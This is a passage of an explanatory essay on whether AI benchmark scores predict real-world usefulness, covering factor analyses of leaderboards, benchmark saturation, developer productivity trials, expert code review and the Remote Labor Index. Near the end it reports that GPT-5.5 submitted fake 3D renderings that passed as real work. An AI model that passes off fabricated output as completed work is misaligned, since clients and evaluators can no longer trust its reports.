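In the Taylor–Russell calculation, failures fell from 5 in 100 to 2 because we treated failure as a low enough point on the same bell curve as every other result, and because we already knew the 5 percent failure rate. We can't get either piece of information from a correlation. Without them, a score can be good enough for choosing between candidates while we still know almost nothing about how often the chosen candidate will fail badly.

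A law firm might have to choose between two AI systems for reviewing contracts. An expert could mark each review out of 100, with a zero meaning the system missed a clause that costs the client a million dollars. In the long run, the systems would receive these marks for every 1,000 contracts.

| Mark | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 500 | 535 |
| 70 | 500 | 455 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Average** | **80** | **80** |

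A benchmark that reports the average mark can't distinguish A from B, and B would score higher on one that reports the median. But B costs its clients ten million dollars per 1,000 contracts. If the firm tried B on 100 contracts, it would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no zeros.

The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. A failure that costs 80 marks and happens once in 1,000 contracts lowers the average by only 0.08. Suppose the firm is choosing among many systems whose ordinary quality has a standard deviation of 5 marks. Half of them never fail and half fail once in 1,000 contracts, regardless of their ordinary quality. A benchmark that measured ordinary quality perfectly and ignored failures would explain more than 99.99 percent of the variance in average performance, but it would not help the firm identify which systems fail.

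A low R² can also make a strong risk factor look weak. Hanley gives the example of lung cancer in a population where half the people smoke, with a risk of 9 percent for smokers and 1 percent for everyone else. Smoking multiplies the risk by nine but explains only 3.4 percent of the variance in who gets the disease. If both risks were a hundred times smaller, the ratio would still be nine, but the explained variance would drop to 0.03 percent. A score that explained 0.03 percent of the variance in an AI system's failures might therefore be an excellent warning sign or useless, depending on how rare the failures were.

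The firm has to count failures to put a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n contracts in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n, so after 1,000 contracts without a failure, the firm can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 contracts without a failure, and they must be representative of the firm's real work. Finding out which system is better on average takes far fewer contracts. If two systems differ by five marks on average and each one's marks vary as much as A's do, testing each on about 63 contracts gives the firm an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

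## How benchmark scores relate to one another across AI models

A law firm choosing between two AI systems would like to know how closely benchmark scores track results in use. Researchers have thousands of benchmark scores but few measurements of those results, so much of the statistical work on benchmarks compares the scores with one another. These comparisons can show whether twelve benchmarks measure twelve different things or mostly the same thing, but not whether what they measure relates to results in use.

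### Models as test-takers

Psychologists have studied human abilities in a similar way for more than a century. They give the same people several tests, calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, and look for a few underlying factors that could produce those correlations. To apply the method to AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as one item in a larger test. In the simplest version, with everything in standard units,

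score = loading × general factor + remainder.

A benchmark's loading is the correlation between its scores and the general factor. The remainders, the parts of the scores that the factor doesn't explain, are unrelated across benchmarks. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the coding benchmarks correlate with one another more strongly than their loadings predict, the researcher adds another factor for them. A factor is only a summary of correlations. It may reflect an ability or anything else that makes some models better than others at everything, such as their size.

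The average correlation largely determines how dominant the general factor looks. If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance (the first principal component) accounts for this share of the total:

(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k.

For twelve benchmarks, a correlation of 0.45 gives 50 percent and a correlation of 0.79 gives 81 percent.

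Test scores correlate less strongly with one another among people than among language models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cite average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between human ability tests, with a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance. Among 591 language models and twelve tests, they found an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for 66 percent. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Half of the AI tests had at least 300 questions, which made their scores very reliable and so raised the correlations between them. Among the other six, which had at most 52 questions, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also alike, since nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a single collection of exam questions.

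Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found much the same pattern in 77 models from 21 families. The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three together about 97 percent. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. They also used equations fitted to weaker models to predict how GPT-4 would score as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks in many steps. The predictions were accurate, but the agent scores also came from benchmarks.

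### One general factor on a 2026 leaderboard

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied newer models using a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work, such as professional assignments, command-line jobs and banking procedures. The other eight cover subjects such as science, coding and reading long documents.

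Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the mean rank correlation, which compares the order of the models instead of their scores, was 0.79. Zhu then counted the factors that were larger than those from a table of random numbers of the same size. The largest factor accounted for as much variance as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks, compared with 1.8 in the random data. The second accounted for only 0.9, compared with 1.6 in the random data, so Zhu counted one factor.

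A model's release date explained about half of the variance in its scores on that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis with three factors, the largest factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points and reported the 14.9-point fall as a failed prediction. The 95 percent interval, which ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, matters more than the narrow miss. The date trend also reflects real improvements in newer models, so it is not simply an error to remove.

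The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, but a hard coding test and a general-knowledge test loaded on it more strongly than two of the four did.

Zhu also tested prediction directly by hiding one economic benchmark at a time. Zhu fitted an equation to four-fifths of the configurations to predict the hidden score from other information, then checked it on the remaining fifth. The table shows the results for the four economic benchmarks, using the best prediction method for each row.

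| Predictors | Explained variance in the hidden scores |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 81% |
| Three factors and facts about the model | 80% |

Three factors predicted slightly better than a plain average, and the difference was statistically significant. This is compatible with finding only one factor, because a second factor has to be large to stand out from random data in a sample of 96, while a little extra information can still improve a prediction. But the improvement is little evidence about economic benchmarks in particular. It was slightly larger on average for the other eight benchmarks, and three factors predicted worse than the average when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. Oddly, the first factor alone explained only 11 percent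 of the variance in the hidden scores. Zhu notes that the data determine that factor's direction poorly, so the average is the fairer stand-in for general ability.

The study's main limitation is that it doesn't compare benchmark scores with any outcome outside the benchmarks. Its R² of 0.77 therefore isn't comparable to the LSAT's 0.14, which is for predicting law school grades. Predicting one benchmark from eleven others is more like predicting a candidate's score on the LSAT's reading section from their logical reasoning scores. As with LSAT scores, grades and legal competence, two known correlations also allow a wide range of values for the third. If one benchmark had a correlation of 0.37 with success in deployment and 0.79 with a second benchmark, the second benchmark's correlation with success could be anything from −0.28 to 0.86.

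### Mixing generations and comparing only the leaders

The range of scores can be too wide among AI models, as well as too narrow, which was the concern with human test-takers. Suppose two benchmarks are unrelated among models of the same generation, but the average new model beats the average old one by four within-generation standard deviations on both. In a sample with equal numbers of old and new models, the correlation between the benchmarks will be 0.80, which is about what Zhu found. Progress over time could therefore produce Zhu's correlations without any link between the skills themselves, though this example doesn't show that it did.

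Two studies suggest that such general differences explain only part of the correlation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared, and model size explained nearly half of the variance in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.474). When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Many developers of leading models no longer publish their models' sizes, so Zhu used release dates. If release date explained half of the variance in each of Zhu's benchmarks, removing its effect would lower an average correlation of 0.79 to about 0.58.

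Removing general differences between models, such as size, can also reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) compares scores on MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, with scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. Across models of all sizes the correlation was about +0.5, because larger models tended to do better on both. Among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), it was −0.68. When two scores are correlated at −0.68, their average correlates with each of them at only about 0.40, so a leaderboard that ranked these models by their average would hide most of the differences between them.

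Comparing only the leading models weakens correlations, for the same reason that selection weakens the LSAT's correlation with law school grades. If a benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with success in deployment across all models, the correlation would be about 0.46 among a group whose scores were a quarter as spread out. The explained variance would fall from 81 to 21 percent.

LSAC can correct for this because every law school has a definite pool of applicants, but AI models have no equivalent pool. Anyone can raise the correlation by adding a hundred obsolete models to a table, so "the correlation across all models" has no fixed meaning. The right range of models depends on the choice someone faces. A company deciding whether to replace a three-year-old model can use a correlation from a wide range, but a company choosing between this month's leading models needs one from models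 released at about the same time. Many published correlations come from wide ranges and are therefore too high for the second company's purpose.

### When every leading model gets nearly everything right

A benchmark on which all the leading models score close to 100 percent can't distinguish between them, so it can't predict which will do best in use. Testing specialists call this saturation, and it can happen quickly. When FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. The early scores also did little to distinguish between models, because when the best model solves 5 percent, nearly all the others are close to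 zero.

Chance becomes a serious problem even before the scores are equal. Suppose the leading models on a 100-question benchmark have true success rates averaging 97 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The luck of which questions appear adds an error of about 1.7 points to each score, so the reliability of the scores within this group is about 0.26. Even if true success rates tracked success in deployment perfectly, the correlation between benchmark scores and success in deployment would be only 0.51. On a harder benchmark, where true rates averaged 50 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability would be 0.80 and the correlation 0.89.

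Combining many benchmarks helps measure a model's capability. In a second paper, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu used this approach to put models on one scale. The estimates were more precise for the strongest fifth of models, with a typical standard error of 0.084, than for the weakest fifth, at 0.187, because laboratories and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected saturation to make the estimates least precise for the best models. Capability on this scale had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models, so the scale still mixes differences between models released around the same time with progress over time.

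In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) kept saturated benchmarks in their analysis because a test that is too easy for leading models may still separate weaker ones that all fail a harder test. They collected developer-reported scores for 354 configurations on 148 benchmarks. Rankings based on the full collection correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 with rankings on held-out benchmarks, slightly better than rankings based on ten well-known benchmarks. However, developers had reported only about a tenth of the possible scores, and nobody knows what the rest would have been.

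### Hundreds of configurations, far fewer independent models

The 901 first-year records at Penn came from 901 different people. A table with hundreds of AI configurations contains much less independent information, because developers release the same model in several settings, other people publish slightly modified open models under new names, and models from one developer share training data and methods.

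Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.50 among 400 configurations. If the configurations were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from 0.42 to 0.57. If they were really 20 models in 20 nearly identical versions each, the interval would run from 0.07 to 0.77. The best estimate is the same in both cases, but in the second the relation could be anything from almost absent to strong.

Ilić and Gignac kept only 591 of the 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, mainly because many of the others were closely related. They used statistical clustering to remove near-copies and then compared the models' names and sizes. The results were very similar when they kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, so the copies had not created the general factor. Zhu merged settings of the same base model, which reduced the 96 complete configurations to 89, and the advantage of three factors over an average stayed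 the same. But neither check makes models from the same developer independent, and Zhu calculated the intervals for the prediction results as if such models were independent.

A better check leaves out all of a developer's models at once. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models between GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and a benchmark of software repairs. The paper also left out one laboratory at a time and predicted its models' science scores from the other laboratories' models, with an average error of 9.2 percentage points. Only four laboratories had at least three models, so this tested whether the relation extends to a new developer in only four cases.

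Benchmarks can also be near-copies of one another. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent reused data from existing ones. Scores on two tests that share questions will agree partly for that reason. Repeated benchmarks also get extra weight in an average. When Lin and Lin added copies of some benchmarks to the table as if they were new, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in a ranking that weighted all benchmarks equally. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced the movement to 0.63 places but made almost no difference to how well the ranking predicted held-out benchmarks.

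### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, though they dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended heavily on answer format. Because some models are related, they calculated most of their uncertainty estimates by resampling whole model families.

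Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated about as strongly across the two categories as within them, so the labels hardly distinguish anything. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often had weak or even negative correlations with one another. A company choosing the least biased model could easily have chosen a different one if it had used another bias benchmark. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several unrelated kinds of behaviour.

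In the same study, scores on two benchmarks tended to agree more if the benchmarks used the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another AI model. Sharing a format had about twice as large an effect as measuring the same concept. One common measure of bias, accuracy on a benchmark called BBQ, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ questions describe an ambiguous situation and ask, for example, which of two people is strong. The correct answer is that the description doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

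Two benchmarks for the same task can disagree even when a single factor seems to explain nearly all the variance in scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that one component explained 95 percent of the variance. Yet two benchmarks that both asked models to identify attackers ranked the same ten models very differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.24. Ignoring ties, that means they agreed on which of two models was better in about 62 percent of pairs. The LSAT does equally well at predicting which of two Penn students will get better grades, but that compares a morning's test with a year of law school rather than two tests of the same task. The audit links the benchmarks' disagreement to differences in how they extract and score answers.

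Few benchmark developers check for such problems. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Among the articles that defined what they were measuring, 47.8 percent used a definition that other researchers dispute. Only 17.1 percent chose any of their questions at random from a defined set of tasks. The choice of questions can greatly affect what a score predicts. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

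### The missing outside criterion

*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, the June 2026 paper that proposes judging leaderboards by predictive validity, would also change how they rank AI agents. Its formula for each agent is

score = α × average result − β × variation in rank across outside tests − γ × spread of results across tasks.

The outside tests would use unseen tasks from the same benchmark, tasks from another part of it (ranking agents on air-conditioning equipment and then testing them on hydraulic pumps, for example), and reworded versions of familiar tasks. The paper does not set the weights α, β and γ, and nobody has yet tested whether the formula predicts anything better than a plain average. The formula rewards agents whose results are steady, which differs from measuring predictive validity, because that is a correlation across a group of agents and can't be calculated for a single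 agent.

The paper's main evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. In the planning part, the correlation between ranks on public and hidden tasks was 0.69 across 20 teams. In the execution part it was −0.13 across 13 teams, and the paper concludes that overall scores don't predict what an operator would see in deployment. That conclusion is too strong. With 13 teams, the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so there could be no relation or one stronger than the LSAT's. The hidden tasks were also a test, not a deployment. The planning results are more informative. The ranking held up fairly well but, as with ImageNet, scores were lower on the new tasks, by an average of 11.3 points.

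No single figure for AI benchmarks corresponds to the LSAT's 14 percent. Law schools grade all their students on much the same courses, but a company that deploys one model doesn't find out how well other models would have done the same work.

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) came closer to an outside criterion than the factor studies did. It tested how well language models could forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, such as adding staff or introducing an AI voice agent. It then tested them on 33 changes that real organisations had made, with the details disguised and the outcomes already known to the researchers. Models that did well on the simulated changes also tended to do well on the real ones, partly because some models were better than others at estimating how uncertain their forecasts were. Nobody acted on the forecasts, so the study measures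 forecasting skill, not the value of using a model to run a call centre. Models could also rank well and still share large errors. In the simulations, models from every developer predicted that a voice agent would cause about five times as many repeat calls as it did.

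## Benchmark scores against results in real work

The most direct way to find out whether an AI system helps people at work is to randomly choose the tasks on which they may use it, then compare the results with those from tasks done without it. Such a trial measures an outcome outside any benchmark. But calculating an R² requires results for many models, and most trials test one system, or a few that people can choose between, so each trial adds only one data point.

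### Trials with people doing the work

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of this kind in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 software developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI was

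S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

Over 246 tasks, AI increased the time the developers took by 19 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent.

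The models' benchmark scores at the time did not indicate a slowdown. The leading models could solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, as METR (2026) noted in a later study of code review. That benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an automated grader tests the model's code.

The two results are compatible because the benchmark measures the model alone, while the trial measured a person working with it. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand and a model gets half of such tasks right. The developer tries the model first, writes instructions, checks the result, and starts again by hand if it is wrong. If the instructions and checking take 20 minutes, the average task takes 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes, and the model saves time. If they take 40 minutes, the average is 70 minutes, which is slower than working by hand.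 The break-even point is 30 minutes. A benchmark score measures how often the model is right but not how long the instructions and checking take.

The trial is strong evidence about these developers because they defined their tasks before the coin toss. Some other field studies count lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise both without any more work getting done. Becker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that found time savings of 21 and 56 percent, but on artificial tasks. In one, the developers built a very basic web server, which probably resembles a lot of the code that models are trained on. However, the trial's 16 developers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

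A randomized trial at Oxford, led by Andrew Bean, found a similar difference between a model alone and a person using it. Members of the public read descriptions of medical problems, then had to identify likely conditions and decide what kind of care to seek. Some could consult a language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone identified relevant conditions far more often than people using them did, and those people did no better than the control group. Users left details out of their questions and sometimes overlooked a correct suggestion in the answer. A medical exam question doesn't test for either problem, because it already contains the relevant details and the examiner reads the whole answer. The participants were acting out scenarios, though, and people who are ill might take more care.

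### How the developer result has changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers, with an interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less time to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed. But the change from 19 percent slower in the first trial to 18 percent faster among the returning developers is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

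METR calls the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided problems that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier.

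For example, suppose developers have 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves no time on 60 of them and cuts the other 40 to half an hour each, so the total falls from 200 hours to 140, a saving of 30 percent. If the developers hold back 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps, the trial includes only 70 tasks, and their total falls from 140 hours to 125, a saving of 11 percent. The missing tasks distort the result much as the missing applicants distort the LSAT's correlation with grades, except that here the developers chose which tasks to leave out.

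METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are weak evidence of how much. The slowdown in the first trial therefore no longer describes current AI tools. It is still good evidence that a model can do well on a software benchmark without saving experts time, and that users can fail to notice that they aren't saving time.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, all participants used AI on the same task. They had eight hours to make a script run as fast as possible. The script fine-tuned a model, which means it trained the model further for some purpose. METR randomly assigned participants Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Developers have less reason to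 refuse this design because nobody has to give up AI, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working by hand. METR could fill in the missing table by repeating the pilot with ten models, which would give ten work results to set beside ten benchmark scores. Each extra model would need its own group of skilled people for a full day, and the results would cover only one task.

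### Experts reviewing the output

Expert review is cheaper than a trial and lets researchers compare several models. For its study of code review, METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. They judged 296 code changes that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all of these changes had passed the automated grader. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers didn't know which changes came from AI.

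The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, so their decisions were partly a matter of taste or chance. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 percent into 50 percent. Acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the automated score on average after this adjustment, compared with 35 points before it. About half the changes that passed the tests would have failed review. Maintainers objected to some changes over style or the project's standards, but others broke something else in the program or didn't solve the problem.

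The 24 points are less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 suggests, because METR calculated that error as if the 68 percent were exact. The 68 percent comes from only 47 human changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent. An acceptance rate of 34 percent would then adjust to somewhere between 43 and 63 percent. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change by mistake. If they sometimes do, the models did worse than the adjusted figures suggest. On the other hand, each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

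Automated graders can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests in coding benchmarks can reject working solutions because the original developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 problems and found that the grader had been wrong on only one.

The review also found differences in code quality that a buyer comparing strong models only by benchmark score would miss. Of the 95 problems in the sample, Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63. Despite these similar scores, METR found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's main improvement over Claude 4 Opus was in code quality, and that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

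Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, has also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models had met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks.

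If every model fails, we can't calculate a correlation between the index and meeting the standard, because the pass-or-fail result doesn't vary. The partial scores are more useful for comparing models, while the pass mark is more useful to a manager deciding whether to hand over the work. The tasks also come from one organisation, so an employer with different work or lower standards might get a different answer.

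### Paid work samples

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is the broadest attempt to build a benchmark from real jobs. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects include architecture, product design, video, games and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set was worth about $144,000.

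An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare it with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where a majority judge the agent's version at least as good as the freelancer's.

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
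| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The July figures come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on an update by the Center for AI Safety.

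In October 2025, nearly 18 percent of the agents' deliveries contained corrupted files, and 36 percent were incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The best agent completed about six projects and the worst about two, so the automation rate barely distinguished them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare pairs of agents on every project and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so with a 98-point lead Manus would win about 64 percent of its comparisons with Gemini. Across the seven agent set-ups, the automation rates and Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.80.

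The evaluators agreed with one another on 94.4 percent of their accept-or-reject decisions, but high agreement is expected when nearly all the work is rejected. Two people who each accepted 3 percent of the work at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time. Disagreement matters more now that agents complete a fifth or two-fifths of the projects, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex.

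Better models account for only part of the rise since October 2025. According to 新智元, the agents in the July round worked with a second AI agent that inspected their work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. The agents had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. A customer who types one request into a chat window would get worse results, so the automation rate is closer to maximum than to typical performance. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects, but if it had failed all the rest, it would still have scored 14.6 percent, well ahead of Opus 4.8.

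The index is still a benchmark, though its tasks come from the market. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and excludes jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. We also shouldn't compare the 41.3 percent with a human score of 100, because a second freelancer's version might not always match the first one's. METR's maintainers similarly rejected a third of the human code changes that their projects had once accepted.

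GDPval resembles real work more than an exam does, but less than whole projects do. According to Mazeika and colleagues, it tests tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. In October 2025, models were already near human level on those tasks, but the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. Tests published that month would thus have encouraged a company that wanted help with a memo, but not one that wanted to hand over a whole job.

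As Zhu recounts, Wan and colleagues (2026) created benchmarks for particular occupations, called EconEvals, and tested whether they predicted GDPval scores better than general benchmarks did. In most comparisons, EconEvals predicted the scores as well or better. Judging benchmarks by what they predict is the right approach, but the outcome here was another test, and the study had only ten models. With ten models, even a correlation of 0.80 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95, which makes it hard to say which of two benchmarks predicts better. In Zhu's own data, benchmarks that imitate paid work correlated almost as strongly with academic benchmarks as with one another, so making a test resemble work doesn't guarantee that it adds much information about the models.

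### A gap in level is not a low correlation

Besides its near-perfect score on FrontierMath's Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer. GPT-6 Astra completes about 21 percent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

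Gaps like these don't by themselves show that benchmarks fail to predict usefulness, though people often cite them as evidence of it. Models' scores can fall while their ranking stays the same, as happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet. A benchmark can also match the general level of success without showing which model is best, as in the last column of this invented example.

| Model | Benchmark score | Success at drafting contracts | Success at tax returns |
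|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| B | 85% | 15% | 80% |
| C | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| D | 95% | 25% | 85% |

For contracts, every model does 70 points worse than on the benchmark, yet the correlation is 1. For tax returns, the average success rate is 87.5 percent, the same as the average benchmark score, but the correlation is zero. An accountant who trusted the benchmark would correctly predict how well the models do on average, but the scores wouldn't help her choose among them.

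The Center for AI Safety found a real case like the contracts column when it tried to replace its human evaluators with AI ones. 新智元 reports that the AI evaluators, calibrated on older models, put the newer models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. That would make their automation rates about 19 and 21 percent instead of 6.3 and 8.3 percent. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake renderings, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

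A firm can correct for a gap in level between two sets of scores if it knows the line that relates them. In the contracts column, it would subtract 70 points. But it needs past results to find that line, and the line also has to hold for the next model. The AI evaluators' calibration didn't hold, even though the order of the models stayed the same.

In November 2026 the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about twice the next best. A saturated benchmark such as FrontierMath's Tier 4 can't show a difference of that size between the leading models, though mathematical ability and performance in paid work may still be related. To estimate the correlation among current models, someone would have to test a dozen or more of them on one harder benchmark and the same set of jobs.

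### Whether benchmarks mislead or run ahead

The gap between benchmark scores and results in real work has two possible explanations. Benchmarks may measure something that matters little to users, in which case systems with higher scores will not be much more useful. Or scores may rise first, with useful work following some months later.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* supports the first reading with 28 cases from medicine, education, software and law. One is a widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Despite good results in its developer's tests, it missed 67 percent of sepsis cases and raised alarms for 18 percent of patients. The cases are worrying for anyone about to deploy such a system, but the paper was written to document disappointments, so we can't estimate a correlation from them alone. A law school that looked only at high scorers who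 failed would learn that high scorers can fail, but not how often low scorers do.

Chen and Stratton (2026) give better evidence for the first reading in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, this was because code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes.

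Suppose a team spends 60 hours writing code and 40 hours reviewing it. If AI makes the writing three times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to 60, and even instant writing would only reduce it to 40. If the AI's extra mistakes lengthen the review to 50 hours, the total with threefold faster writing is 70 hours. The team then works about 1.4 times as fast overall, so a benchmark that correctly measured the threefold gain in writing would overstate the gain to the team.

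The Remote Labor Index supports the second reading. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, which would be surprising if progress on benchmarks were unrelated to progress on whole projects. Arithmetic can also explain why the rise came late. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, a model meets each one independently with the same probability, and the client rejects the work if any requirement is unmet.

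| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

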